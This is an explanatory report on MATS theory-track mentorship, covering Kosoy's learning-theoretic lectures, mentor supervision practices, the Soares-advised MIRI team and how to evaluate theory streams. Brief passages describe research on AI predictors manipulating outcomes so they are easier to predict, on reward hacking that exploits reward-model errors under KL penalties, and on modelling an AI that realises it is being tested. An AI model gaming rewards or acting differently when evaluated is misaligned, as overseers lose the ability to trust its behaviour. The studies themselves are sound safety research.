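Kosoy recorded lectures for her scholars in what she called the Winter 2024 cohort. This must be the Winter 2023-24 cohort, because she published the recordings in October 2024, before the 2024-25 cohort started. *Video lectures on the learning theoretic agenda* lists more than twenty lectures.

The lectures begin with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI assigns weight to every environment that a computer program could generate, with more weight on simpler ones. No real computer could run it, so it is a starting point for asking what a theory of realistic agents would need. The fourth lecture covers nonrealizability, and the next three cover traps. Later lectures cover infra-Bayesianism, learnability and a proposed measure of the degree to which something is an agent.

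Several lectures cover Newcombian problems, in which the environment contains a good predictor of the agent. In Newcomb's original problem, a predictor offers someone two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and a closed one. The person may take both or only the closed one. The predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the person to take only that box, and nothing if it expected them to take both.

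These problems give an agent a reason to care about predictions of its own behaviour, and Kosoy thinks ordinary hypotheses fail in such cases. Gelb shows how to treat them as learning problems by having the agent face the same situation repeatedly. She examines several versions of Newcomb's problem and two related puzzles, and argues that an infra-Bayesian agent acts optimally in cases where each of the two standard decision theories fails. Causal decision theory recommends acts for what they would cause, while evidential decision theory recommends acts that would be good news. The result requires a condition called pseudocausality, so it doesn't cover every situation with a predictor.

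Two lectures cover infra-Bayesian haggling, a proposed way for agents to learn to cooperate when they play the same game many times. As a MATS scholar, Hanna Gabor expanded Kosoy's draft on the subject into a more accessible post, *Infra-Bayesian haggling* (2024), for people looking for a research direction in the agenda.

Kosoy left two important topics out of the lectures: metacognitive agents, on which she had already recorded a talk, and infra-Bayesian physicalism, the framework that Physicalist Superimitation depends on. Someone who watches only the lectures will learn the theory of imprecise hypotheses without the part that connects it most directly to learning a user's values. Kosoy also apologised for the poor sound quality.

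### The earlier cohort and its research sprint

Gergely Szucs, who posts as Yegreg, wrote *Non-Unitary Quantum Logic* during the research sprint of Kosoy's earlier cohort, in Winter 2022-23, and published it on 16 February 2023. In quantum mechanics, a unitary change preserves the total probability of all outcomes. In 2024 he published *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which grew out of a question from Kosoy, who also contributed several of the main ideas and mentored him.

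Quantum mechanics is relevant to alignment because an AI system may revise its model of what the world is made of. If its developers define its goal in terms of solid objects with exact positions, and it then learns that particles don't have exact positions, the goal needs a new meaning. Wentworth's problem of matching an AI system's concepts to human ones is similar.

In the comments on his 2024 post, Szucs explained that the physicalist approach defines the agent's losses by which computations the universe carries out, since the same computation can exist under different theories of physics. For example, a person's thoughts might count as a computation whether the person consists of classical particles or quantum fields. The agent also has to reason about computations that include its own source code, and Szucs thought this was why it needed imprecise hypotheses.

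He also gave a case where simple worst-case reasoning works badly. If an agent treats all the branches of a quantum multiverse as one imprecise hypothesis and prepares for the worst branch, it ignores the amplitudes, which determine how much weight each branch should get. Physicalism was partly an attempt to do better, although Szucs described the framework as still somewhat tentative.

### Cohorts and scholar numbers

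Clear evidence shows that Kosoy mentored in Winter 2022-23 and Winter 2023-24, and she may have had scholars later. In a comment on her reading list, she wrote that she kept using it with her MATS scholars and mentioned that the video lectures had recently become available. She must therefore have written the comment after October 2024, more than six months after the Winter 2023-24 cohort finished its main phase. This is weak evidence of a third cohort, because she could have been describing her usual practice.

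Neither MATS nor Kosoy published the number of scholars in her stream. In 2025 she linked to five projects by former MATS scholars as examples, but some scholars may have completed more than one, and there may have been other projects. This is too little information to calculate papers per scholar for a comparison with a larger stream.

### The 2025 mentorship programme

In February 2025 Kosoy tried to set up her own programme. *[Closed] Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme* describes a plan to accept two to four people for three months, from about 31 May to 31 August. Participants would receive a stipend and work mostly online, with a two-week workshop in Israel or Europe.

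Kosoy expected a typical applicant to be a PhD student or postdoc in mathematics or computer science. As in her MATS stream, applicants needed to have proved original theorems and had to answer a set of mathematical problems. A strong candidate would have at least one academic publication, preprint or comparable piece of work. She did not require formal qualifications, which is consistent with her own career. She had a bachelor's degree in mathematics and worked for years as a software engineer before moving into alignment, and only later became a PhD student at the Technion in Israel.

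Participants would choose a project from her list, alone or in a group. The examples included:

- metacognitive agents;
- compositional control theory;
- when an agent can learn decision rules based on credal sets;
- "selection theorems" from algorithmic information theory, the study of how short a program can produce a given piece of data;
- string diagrams for credal sets.

The planned output was modest compared with the entry requirements. In a typical three-month project, a participant would explain an existing idea in the agenda in more detail or more rigorously, and possibly prove some basic results needed for further work. Kosoy thought this was comparable to what her MATS scholars had done. A funder should therefore not expect a major theorem, even from a participant with research experience.

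Kosoy described interest in the stream as modest and asked people why they had not applied. One person had put off deciding until after an online learning theory course that spring. Another wanted to see the projects before starting a long application, so Kosoy added example projects. Two comments are too few to explain the low interest, but publishing projects first is an easy improvement for any theory stream with a demanding test.

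She later cancelled the programme for lack of funding. She had written that the agenda had many research directions that people could work on in parallel, so in 2025 the obstacles included both a lack of money and a shortage of qualified people. The programme had only two to four places, so it could have run even if few people were interested.

### A course before the research

The online course was meant to prepare people earlier. Szucs, who had worked with Kosoy for two years, and a colleague announced it in January 2025. He had written a set of questions for an AI safety workshop the previous summer, and the organisers wanted to teach everything needed to answer them. They realised this would take a long time, so they started with a six-week trial.

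Participants needed the mathematical ability of a mathematics graduate, but no prior knowledge of the subject. Each week they had an hour's lecture, an hour's discussion and about two hours of homework. They paid $200, which the organisers would refund in full to those who completed the course.

This came to 24 hours of work and covered only the first part of the material leading to infra-Bayesianism. The course covered topics such as how many examples an algorithm needs and which sets of hypotheses it can learn. The organisers asked applicants to solve two entry questions, one fairly easy and one hard, and invited partial answers. This let them find people of similar ability and adjust the course to suit them.

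In October 2025 Kosoy published recordings of lectures and homework discussions on statistical learning theory, along with the homework and lecture notes. The recordings are almost certainly from this course. She recommended the material to people who wanted to work on the agenda but needed to catch up on the background. The organisers had no plans to repeat the course, though they invited people to say if they were interested.

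Judging by the course, a good mathematics graduate needs weeks of part-time study to learn the basics, and probably months to reach the agenda's own research questions. That would take up much of a ten- or twelve-week MATS cohort. A mentor running a similar stream could send accepted scholars the recorded course at least two months before the start, ideally with pay for the time. Otherwise the stream will mostly suit people who have already studied the subject or can afford to prepare without pay.

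### Where Kosoy mentors now

When Kosoy cancelled her own programme, she suggested PIBBSS, a separate research fellowship, as an alternative. In January 2026 she invited applications to work with her there that summer. She kept almost the same requirements and again offered projects similar to those of her MATS scholars, but PIBBSS could add its own selection criteria.

Applications for that summer have closed. Kosoy said that, if funding allowed, exceptional fellows might later receive a paid research fellowship at CORAL, where she is research lead. She also directs AI research at ALTER, a nonprofit, and says her doctoral research is the same as her work for the two organisations.

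## How theory mentors supervised research

A theory scholar typically talks with their mentor for one to three hours in a 40-hour week. Much of the mentor's influence therefore comes from helping to choose the problem and noticing when the work on it has stalled.

### Meetings and projects in 2026

The arrangements below are plans that mentors in the 2026 Theory track described to applicants, and practice may have differed.

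| Stream | Regular meetings | Choice of project |
|---|---|---|
| Abram Demski | One hour alone with him each week, plus a two-hour group meeting | Scholar and mentor discuss options and settle on a topic by week 2 |
| ARC | At least one hour a week with a mentor, often two or three | Scholar and mentor decide together, within ARC's research goals |
| George Robinson | Not specified | Scholars try several problems and work almost entirely on one by week 3 |
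| Singular learning theory | A weekly team meeting with both mentors, plus an individual meeting every other week | Mentors suggest several options |
| Moral status of AI | One hour a week online | Scholar and mentor talk through ideas |
| Lee Sharkey | One hour a week, with messages almost daily | Scholar and mentor reach a consensus |

Demski starts with the question of when an agent can trust itself, which he already considers difficult, and hopes to work up to the question of when people can trust an AI system. He told applicants to MATS that past behaviour is a weaker guide to what intelligent agents will do, because they can deliberately break a pattern. He also has a more speculative project to guess what engineering advice would follow from a finished theory and try it on today's systems. His scholars work mainly with him, though outside collaborators may join the group meeting.

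ARC wants to explain what a neural network does from its internal structure, and Robinson's projects, as MATS describes them, are closely related. Most concern mechanistic estimation, which means working out a quantity from a system's structure instead of estimating it by random sampling, as researchers normally would. For example, suppose one unit in a network outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, and the inputs follow a standard normal distribution. A researcher could estimate the average output by trying 10,000 random inputs, with a standard error of about 0.006, or use the unit's definition to calculate the average directly as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. It is hard to do something similar for a large network, where the units affect one another. Robinson's scholars can also study heuristic arguments, which give good reasons to believe a mathematical statement without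 proving it.

The singular learning theory group applies its mathematics to interpretability and alignment, and even its theorists should expect to run some experiments. Scholars arrange extra calls among themselves when they need help with code.

ARC's scholars have the most company. According to MATS, they usually work in ARC's Berkeley offices and spend about a quarter of their time collaborating or learning about other people's research. Demski is based in Grand Rapids, so he probably meets scholars in Berkeley online, and they have to find day-to-day company among scholars from other streams.

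These hours are typical for MATS. Rocket and colleagues found that the median scholar across all fields in Winter 2023-24 reported two hours a week of communication with their mentor. The timetable for choosing a project is typical too. According to MATS, dozens of researchers pitch projects at the start of the empirical megastream, scholars have about a week to try some of them, and they begin work on their assigned projects in week 2. But a theory scholar may spend the first two weeks finding out whether there is a precise question to work on, while a researcher who pitches an experiment has usually worked out roughly what to measure.

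Robinson's trial period deals with this better than discussion alone, because a scholar who works on a problem for a few days learns things about its difficulty that a conversation can miss. But the trial takes up to a fifth of a ten-week program, and a hard problem can look promising for much longer than a few days. Sharkey, by contrast, won't tell scholars to work on a particular direction, because he thinks good research depends on their own motivation.

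### Nate Soares's team at MIRI

Nobody appears to have published a first-hand account of supervision in the stream that Soares ran with Vivek Hebbar in Winter 2022-23. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) is the closest. It is a written conversation about a team that Soares advised at MIRI from September 2022. Hebbar, Peter Barnett and Thomas Kwa formed the team, and James Lucassen and Thomas Larsen joined from MATS around January 2023. According to MATS, Larsen had been in Soares's stream and continued his MATS work at MIRI. He credits MATS with more than tripling how fast he learned about alignment, but his testimonial does not describe the supervision. The team and the stream shared mentors and at least one scholar, but the stream may have had a different schedule.

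The team began with the "sharp left turn", the idea that an AI system's abilities might suddenly extend to new situations while its alignment does not. It later moved to basic questions about how an ideal goal-directed agent would think.

Soares spent about one week in six with the team, for around four hours a day. If that meant five days, it averaged 3.3 hours a week (20 hours every six weeks), slightly more than Demski offers, even counting his group meeting. But the team could spend the five weeks in between working on something Soares thought was a dead end. Kwa wanted a short meeting every week, which Soares said would be a greater burden on him. Barnett thought the team often lost several months on work that Soares did not find promising, and that this was avoidable.

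Kwa also asked Soares which smaller projects he would approve of. They came up with two, and Kwa worked on them intermittently for a few months without much progress. When Kwa went back for advice, Soares said he had never been excited about either. He had only meant that Kwa might learn something by following his own curiosity. A mentor can prevent this kind of misunderstanding by saying whether they believe in a project or merely don't object to it.

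Soares skimmed the conversation and replied after the others had written most of it. As he remembered it, Hebbar had asked him to mentor the group, and he had been happy to fund it but reluctant to give it much personal attention. They compromised on occasional attention, which both regretted. He thought this explained many of the problems. His account is a reasonable defence, but it also shows the risk of setting up a theory stream around a mentor with very little time.

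Members disagreed about how well the arrangement worked. Kwa was disappointed with the results. Soares became visibly distressed when he thought someone had misunderstood, which made it hard for Kwa to disagree with him. Jeremy Gillen, who joined in May 2023, accepted that communication problems had roughly halved the team's speed and that the team had failed to solve any part of alignment. But he said he had learned more in six months than at any other time in his life. In the last few months, Soares had looked at the team's research and pointed out where it was going wrong, which Gillen found extremely valuable. Hebbar was still working on a direction he had started in June and said he would not have found it without Soares.

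Much of the disagreement was about "deconfusion", the work of turning a vague puzzle into a question precise enough to answer. Kwa complained that the team lacked concrete problems. Gillen found this odd, because he thought they were there to learn how to produce them. He gave an example of how the work went:

1. He wanted a simple model of an agent that learns more about the world without changing what its goal means.
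2. He gave the agent a world model made of linked variables, so that it could replace one part with a more detailed version and leave the goal alone.
3. Barnett pointed out that this agent apparently couldn't plan to gather evidence.
4. They worked through small cases and changed the model until it seemed able to.
5. The agent now had to model its own future planning, which raised a new set of difficulties.

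Gillen ended up with problems that earlier researchers had studied, and a better understanding of why they had studied them. The exercise produced nothing new for the field, but it was probably good training, and a mentor who judged it only by new results would have stopped it too early.

Kwa replied that people learn best on problems they can solve at least half the time, and that the team's success rate was lower. He may well be right about beginners. A mentor can lower the difficulty by starting a scholar on a confusion that someone has already resolved, then comparing the scholar's answer with the existing one before moving to an open confusion.

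Secrecy made outside feedback harder to get. The team did not pass on Soares's ideas without his approval, in case they helped companies build more powerful AI. Since the team's own ideas often grew out of Soares's, Kwa said members had little incentive to share anything. In the comments under *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, Soares wrote that his agreement was with Hebbar and left decisions about sharing to Hebbar's judgement, though he suspected the rest of the team had not understood this. The team eventually spoke to Buck Shlegeris, whose objections were strong enough that Kwa would have left sooner if he had heard them earlier. This is a good reason to include outsiders early, as Demski may do in his group meetings.

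### Research managers and the midpoint plan

Scholars can also get help from MATS staff. The current system grew out of a trial in autumn 2023, when a staff member began holding a compulsory weekly check-in with each of Ethan Perez's scholars. The staff member asked scholars how their projects were going, what was holding them up, what computing power they needed and whether they had feedback for Perez. The staff member then sent Perez a weekly report. Perez said these reports provided almost all the value of his own individual check-ins.

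Perez supervises experiments, so the method probably transfers only partly to theory. A research manager who isn't a mathematician can't tell whether a lemma is false. But the manager can notice when a scholar has named the same obstacle three weeks in a row and suggest raising it with the mentor, which might have saved Soares's team months.

The Winter 2023-24 survey suggests that research management had a modest benefit. The median scholar thought it had gained them ten productive hours and valued it at $1,000, while the median mentor reported gaining four hours and valued it at $3,000. MATS did not report answers from theory streams separately, so the results don't show whether theorists found research managers more or less useful than others did.

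Research managers support scholars but also report to mentors, and these roles are in tension. In the earlier coaching system, MATS wanted to keep support separate from evaluation so that scholars could raise problems they would not take to their mentor. With research managers, MATS planned to share information with mentors only if the scholar consented. Someone like Kwa, who was afraid to voice disagreements, would need to be sure that a manager would keep a conversation private, especially if they depended on a single theorist.

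Halfway through the program, scholars submit the research plan. In Winter 2023-24 it had to describe:

- the risk from AI that motivated the research;
- how the research might reduce that risk;
- a project with specific, measurable goals and a timetable.

Ten former scholars graded the plans, and the median mark was 76 out of 100. The middle requirement helps theorists, who can easily pursue an interesting question with no bearing on alignment. Kwa listed the lack of a clear route to impact as one of his own project's main faults.

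Measurable goals are harder to set for theory work. "Understand self-trust" isn't measurable, and "prove the theorem by March" may be impossible because the theorem could be false. A theorist could instead promise to test a definition against five named examples by a certain date, or to find either a proof or a counterexample for one special case. The mentor can check either goal, and neither assumes a particular result. The plan is also a natural place for the scholar to state what would make them drop the problem.

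The closing symposium similarly affects how scholars present their work. In Winter 2023-24, each scholar gave a ten-minute talk to other scholars and members of the local AI safety community. MATS (2026) describes a poster session instead. A poster gives theorists more chance to explain definitions to people who want the details, whereas ten minutes is barely enough to state a theorem and explain why it matters.

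Seminars seem to matter less. MATS hosted 12 seminars in Winter 2023-24, with guest speakers including Vanessa Kosoy and Jesse Hoogland, who works on singular learning theory. The median scholar considered seminars a small part of the program's value and the shared office a significant part. In Winter 2022-23, scholars ran their own study group on linear algebra, which might be more useful to a theorist than most of the seminars.

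### Program length and the extension

In the ten-week Autumn 2026 program, a scholar who settles on a topic at the end of week 2 has about three weeks before the midpoint and eight before the end. The Winter 2027 program is two weeks longer, which would give the scholar a quarter more time on the topic.

Eight weeks can be enough to answer a limited question within an existing theory, or to explain or extend a mentor's draft. For example, a scholar working on mechanistic estimation can check a proposed formula against random sampling and find a mistake the same afternoon. Scholars in the Theory track don't need a finished theorem, because MATS also accepts conceptual write-ups and technical reports as results.

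The schedule is much worse for someone who needs a new concept. In a comment on Kwa's conversation, aysja defended slow deconfusion work by pointing to Darwin, who by this account took more than a year to get from selection by animal breeders to selection in nature. An observer could have seen very little progress after ten weeks of good work, though one famous success is not enough to estimate how long a typical problem takes. But more time would not have helped Kwa's team much unless someone could also tell them which problems to drop. They spent between a few days and a few months on each direction before abandoning it, and Kwa felt they learned very little from the failures.

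Ten weeks is short for experiments too. MATS reported that almost all the scholars who continued after the Winter 2023-24 cohort said they had only just begun to build momentum. They described the extension as time to finish experiments and write papers. A theorist may use it to find out whether the original definitions were right. A six-month extension after a ten-week program gives a scholar about 34 weeks on the chosen problem instead of eight.

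MATS says about 75% of scholars now continue into the extension, which makes up about 60% of all scholar time in the program. It selects them using mentors' endorsements and a double-blind review of the two milestones, so a theorist has to look promising soon after choosing a problem. A reviewer from another field may see little in a half-finished definition, so the mentor's endorsement probably matters more for theory than for an experiment with early results. MATS now funds extensions itself, which has helped. In 2024 scholars generally needed outside funding, so a sceptical grantmaker could end a theory project that the mentor wanted to continue.

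Mentors usually meet scholars less often during the extension than in the main program, and in 2024 scholars found research managers more helpful during the extension. About 45% of scholars worked remotely. Conference deadlines on 22 and 29 May came less than two months after the extension began, and MATS says such deadlines tend to shape what scholars focus on. These deadlines may suit someone with experiments to finish, but could push a theorist to publish a minor result instead of fixing a faulty assumption. A theorist can instead set a date for presenting the full argument to a critic. Mentors who cut their hours could still keep a short meeting every week or two, since a theorist working alone can easily spend a month on a mistake the mentor would have spotted in minutes.

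## What theory scholars produced and how to judge a stream

Most of the theory scholars whose careers are publicly known still work on AI safety, but few still work on the theory their mentors taught them. Whether a stream like that has succeeded depends on what the person judging it wanted from it.

### Where the scholars went

Thomas Larsen worked with John Wentworth in Summer 2022 and with Nate Soares the following winter. During that time he wrote a detailed overview of approaches to AI safety. According to MATS, he continued his work at MIRI, then left to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation. He is now a researcher at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, and also helps run a grantmaking fund. So two of MATS's most theoretical mentors trained someone who went into policy and forecasting. The training may well help him judge other people's research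 proposals, but that benefit would not show up in a count of theorems or theorists.

The table covers Larsen and five other scholars whose work after MATS is on record.

| Scholar | Mentor | Early work | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Larsen | Wentworth, then Soares | Overview of AI safety approaches | AI Futures Project |
| Johannes Treutlein | Hubinger | Two papers on predictions and predictive models | Anthropic, testing alignment methods for weaknesses |
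| Jesse Hoogland | Hubinger | Helped organise two conferences, one of them on singular learning theory | Executive director of Timaeus, which studies that theory |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Hubinger | Posts on interpretability | Chief executive of Apollo Research |
| Nina Panickssery | Hubinger | A method for steering the language model Llama 2 | Anthropic |
| Gergely Szucs | Kosoy | Posts on quantum mechanics and infra-Bayesianism | Taught a course on learning theory in 2025 |

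Szucs is the clearest case of a scholar who stayed with the mentor's agenda. Hoogland stayed in theory but switched to singular learning theory, and had returned to MATS as a mentor by Winter 2023-24. Singular learning theory now has its own stream in the Theory track, so Hubinger's stream indirectly helped start another.

MATS profiles 13 alumni on its home page and identifies none of them as a scholar of Vanessa Kosoy or Abram Demski. The page is an advertisement, so it favours people who founded organisations or joined well-known ones, and someone who spent three years on an unfinished proof would probably not appear there.

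### What became of the MIRI group

In 2024 Ryan Kidd wrote that he would have been excited to see five MATS alumni continue their "empirical agent foundations" research at MIRI. The five were Vivek Hebbar, Jeremy Gillen, Peter Barnett, James Lucassen and Thomas Kwa. They and Larsen made up the team that Soares advised from 2022 to 2023.

In the conversation that Bird Concept and colleagues published, Barnett explained why the team moved from the sharp left turn to more basic questions. The team first asked how various alignment proposals would fail, and a possible goal was a paper that would do for the sharp left turn what *Risks from Learned Optimization* had done for its subject. The members then tried to understand Soares's own view of the problem, which changed what they studied. Around June 2023 they finally understood what Soares wanted from them and began practising specific research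 methods, but Barnett thought this came too late.

They never wrote the paper, but they found two difficulties that ruled out many of the proposals they considered. An agent that can think about its own thinking may change in ways its developers did not foresee, and its concepts may stop meaning what the developers intended. For example, Kwa thought such an agent might rewrite all its concepts in a more efficient form, or invent a branch of moral philosophy that changed its priorities. He concluded that the full problem was out of reach for now.

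MIRI does not seem to have published a reason for ending the research. Kwa went part-time in March 2023 because the project was producing too few concrete problems, and left in September. He believed MIRI was not hiring for that kind of theory by then. MIRI also adopted a strategy centred on policy and outreach, which would have left less room for the work (MIRI, 2024). The members' disappointment and MIRI's change of direction could each explain why the research ended, and it is hard to say which mattered more.

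The members went in different directions:

- Larsen moved into policy and then forecasting.
- Barnett joined MIRI's Technical Governance Team, where he works on the uses and limits of AI evaluations.
- Kwa looked for projects with faster feedback, and was most excited about interpretability and control.
- Gillen planned to practise on smaller problems, such as giving a simple simulated agent a goal that is hard to observe. He also meant to pursue two research questions that still seemed promising.
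- Hebbar was still working on the direction he had begun that June.

Kidd counts "a MIRI team" among the research organisations that MATS alumni have founded, alongside Apollo Research. If he means this team, it is a success when measured by organisations founded, but a failure by Gillen's standard of solving part of alignment.

Kwa had joined expecting a small chance of a very large payoff, such as a much better understanding of how to build an aligned AI. One team's failure is poor evidence against a bet like that. If one such team in 20 succeeded, a funder who backed five would see all five fail 77% of the time (0.95⁵). A funder can learn more from whether the team dropped bad ideas quickly, and Kwa's and Barnett's accounts suggest that it did not.

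### Three examples of formal work

Treutlein's *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* appeared at a conference in 2023. A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report their true beliefs. This works if the forecast doesn't affect the event, but a performative prediction does, as when a forecast of a bank run frightens customers into withdrawing their money.

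For example, suppose the chance of a run is 20% if the forecaster announces 0%, and rises by half a percentage point for each percentage point the forecaster announces. The forecaster's penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where a run counts as 1 and no run as 0.

| Announced chance | Actual chance that results | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
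| 40% | 40% | 0.24 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.30 |

Only the 40% forecast is accurate once everyone has heard it, but the forecaster gets a lower penalty by announcing 0%. An AI system trained to predict well might similarly learn to make predictions that push the world towards outcomes that are easy to predict. The project is a good model for scholars because it turns a vague worry about AI predictors into an answerable question about scoring rules. It also had an early use, since MATS describes it as a follow-up to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, which Treutlein wrote with Hubinger as a result of the program. This is weaker evidence of value than use by an unconnected researcher, because the same person continued the work.

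About eight months after leaving MIRI, Kwa published *Catastrophic Goodhart*, the work on penalties for drifting from an original model. To see its central idea, suppose a model moves a small share ε of its answers to ones with a reward above some high level t. The average reward rises by roughly ε × t or more. KL divergence, the usual measure of drift, rises by at most ε × ln(1/P), where P is the original model's chance of giving an answer with a reward above t.

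Let ε be 1 in 1,000 and t be 1,000,000:

| How common extreme rewards are | Gain in average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly common, P = 1/t² | At least about 1,000 | At most 0.03 |
| Very rare, P = e⁻ᵗ | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |

In the first case, the change barely increases the penalty. Only one answer in 1,000 changes, and if the extreme rewards come from errors in the reward model, the new answers are no better than the old ones. The result depends on a condition that researchers can check in real reward models, as Kwa and his coauthors did. A theorist who states a condition like this gives empirical researchers something definite to measure.

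Foxabbott, Subramani and colleagues instead produced a new way to represent a problem. They started from multi-agent influence diagrams, which show uncertain events, decisions and payoffs as a network, along with what each agent knows when it acts. Their version can also represent what agents believe about one another's beliefs. It could describe a developer testing an AI system that may have realised it is being tested, where the developer may be wrong about what the system believes. A framework should be judged by whether other people use it to solve problems they could not easily state before, and that can take years.

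### Papers, posts and votes

*Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, MATS's analysis of its selection process, states that scholar quality can't be observed directly and uses mentor ratings, research-plan scores and publications instead. All three can mislead someone judging a theory stream.

MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* shows how much publication counts depend on time. Among people whose last cohort was the main Summer 2024 program, 26 of 42 (62%) had published something, compared with 31 of 33 (94%) among those who went on to its extension. The extension rate is higher partly because MATS chose promising projects to extend. For Winter 2026 the figure was 12 of 87 (14%), but MATS made that count about six weeks after that cohort's closing symposium. Counting too early will understate what theorists produce, because their results usually take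 longer.

Average citation counts can also be misleading, because a single popular experimental paper can easily account for most of a small stream's citations. In the main Summer 2024 group, the median person had one publication, while the mean number of citations was 33. Publication pressure also affects what scholars choose to do. Rocket and colleagues found that more than 60% of Winter 2023-24 scholars still saw their publication record as an obstacle when the program ended. This adds to the pressure that conference deadlines put on theorists to publish minor results.

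Surveys of the field have a similar bias. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* tries to include early work that is hard to assess, but says it mostly captures problems people can already write papers about. A new theory's absence from the review is therefore weak evidence against it.

Counting forum posts avoids some of these delays. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 45% of the 72 respondents reported a LessWrong post, the most common type of publication. But votes on posts mainly measure interest. Kwa's list of posts showed 178 points and 54 comments for the conversation about his frustrating year at MIRI, 62 points and 10 comments for *Catastrophic Goodhart*, and 12 points and no comments for that post's mathematical appendix.

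The grades for scholars' research plans are a poor guide too, because they barely predict how the research will turn out. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compared the grades with mentor ratings in three cohorts and found correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlations with whether a scholar later published were between −0.03 and 0.08. Writing a plan may still help a theorist think.

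### Mentor ratings and what predicts them

Theory mentors can recognise progress that an outsider would miss, which is a reason to use their ratings. MATS asks mentors to rate scholars on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission. However, MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single factor explained 60–69% of the variation in the ratings, depending on the cohort. It calls this a halo effect, meaning that a mentor who likes a scholar tends to give high marks for everything. Good scholars may also really be good at all four, and we can't tell from the ratings alone which explanation is right.

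Most ratings are high, which makes them less informative. *MATS fellow selection* reports an average between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in each of four cohorts. MATS reported that mentors in Summer 2023 rated their enthusiasm for 94% of scholars' continued research at 7 or higher.

The problem is worse for a theorist who works alone. The mentor probably chose the scholar, helped choose the project and believes in the agenda, so a high rating from the mentor may show only that the two agree about what matters. An outside theorist could read one result from each scholar and judge whether the claim is correct and its assumptions are plausible. That would take a few hours per scholar and catch errors that the mentor shares.

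Another part of the unsigned 2026 analysis, *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, measured how well information from applications predicted the ratings. The features included education, coding-test scores and counts of relevant experience. For the two later cohorts, the features also included reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation.

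Some of the match could be due to chance. Even k irrelevant features will, on average, explain about k/(n − 1) of the variance among n scholars. The last column assumes five features in the first cohort and nine in the others, which is the count if MATS treated each of three experience levels as a separate feature.

| Cohort | Scholars | Variance explained | Expected from irrelevant features |
|---|---|---|---|
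| Winter 2024-25 | 57 | 8% | 9% |
| Summer 2025 | 67 | 34% | 14% |
| Winter 2026 | 55 | 26% | 17% |

Applications reportedly explained less than 25% of the variance, but two of the analysis's three figures are higher. Allowing for chance, the features probably had no useful predictive power in the first cohort and moderate predictive power in the second. The figures don't separate theory from other tracks, so they don't show whether theorists' performance is easier or harder to predict.

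The figures also cover only people whom MATS accepted, and coding tests show why this matters. Across three cohorts, applicants with high scores were more likely to get in, but scores had almost no correlation with mentor ratings, and *MATS fellow selection* recommends giving the test less weight. But applicants with low coding scores probably needed other strengths to get in. Among accepted scholars, those strengths could cancel out the effect of the coding score even if the test helps choose between applicants. The same problem would arise if Kosoy compared her scholars' answers to her mathematical problems with how well they did later.

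A theory mentor could still record each scholar's application scores and later results. A mentor with three scholars per cohort and two cohorts a year would need five years to reach 30 scholars, so mentors would learn faster by pooling their records.

### Staying in AI safety and staying in theory

MATS reports that 80% of alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. In an earlier announcement, it said that about 80% worked directly in AI safety or security and around 10% had co-founded AI safety startups. These figures cover alumni from every track. Larsen, Barnett and Panickssery would count towards the 80%, though none now does theory in the narrow sense. The figure could stay the same even if every theory scholar switched to experiments or policy.

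A funder who wants more people in AI safety can reasonably use that figure, but one who wants more agent-foundations researchers needs to ask alumni what question they are working on, because job titles are not enough to tell. One respondent to the alumni survey worked on splitting neural networks into understandable parts, which looks like ordinary interpretability, but they were still working towards agent foundations. They thought good interpretability would let agent foundations "start properly", and that agent foundations would then do the same for alignment.

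A scholar's decision to leave an agenda can also be a good outcome. Kwa left MIRI thinking that agent foundations was progressing too slowly and that alignment researchers probably didn't need the theory to get ahead of their knowledge of machine learning. He pointed to biology, where John von Neumann worked out from theory that hereditary information must be digital, but it took X-ray data to reveal the structure of DNA. The commenter aysja disagreed, and Kwa added notes saying that her reply gave important context to this example and had changed his mind about a similar one. If Kwa is right about agent foundations, a stream that helps scholars find this out within a year has helped them.

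Scholars may stay with their mentor's agenda because it is the only one they know well enough to get a grant for. Anyone judging a stream should therefore ask people who stayed what result would make them leave, and people who left what they had learned. Answers that mention a specific failed definition or theorem are better evidence of good training than the decision to stay or leave.

### What they would have done without MATS

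None of these measures shows how much difference MATS made. Larsen estimates that MATS more than tripled his rate of learning compared with studying infra-Bayesianism alone, which he expects he would otherwise have done because he liked mathematics and had no view of his own about which parts of alignment mattered. This is useful testimony about his experience, but he didn't measure his learning, he can't observe the year he would have had, and MATS chose to publish his statement. His estimate also mixes learning faster with learning different things. Infra-Bayesianism is the core of Kosoy's agenda, so she might not consider his alternative year a waste.

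Other scholars had good alternatives too. In Summer 2023, 50% said they might have done independent research without MATS, 46% said they might have studied independently, and 41% said they might have worked at a technology company (scholars could choose more than one answer). In Winter 2023-24, only eight said they would most likely have done alignment research with a mentor even without MATS. Mentorship was therefore hard to find elsewhere, though a scholar working alone might still have proved a theorem.

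In the 2024 alumni survey, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. "Possibly" is a weak claim, and only 46% of the alumni surveyed responded. One respondent, who had organised two conferences on singular learning theory, said that probably no version of them would have happened without MATS, but also that MATS had sped them up both by less than six months and by more than six months. These answers are hard to reconcile, so anyone judging a stream should not add up such estimates as if they were measurements.

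MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery* covers a later survey, in 2025, with 123 respondents. They credited MATS mostly with giving them connections and a stronger CV, and less with directly improving their skills. MATS warns that people chose whether to respond and that successful alumni were probably overrepresented. The results aren't broken down for theorists, who may depend more on what a mentor teaches them because fewer employers want their skills.

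Kidd has argued that MATS scholars should be compared with junior researchers who get funding, move to a research hub and hope to find a mentor. This is fairer than comparing scholars with people who do nothing. MATS could approximate this comparison by following applicants who narrowly missed a place. In Summer 2026, 36 people who had chosen Theory received offers and 39 went on the waiting list. In 2028, MATS could ask both groups what they are working on and have theorists assess each person's best result without knowing which group it came from.

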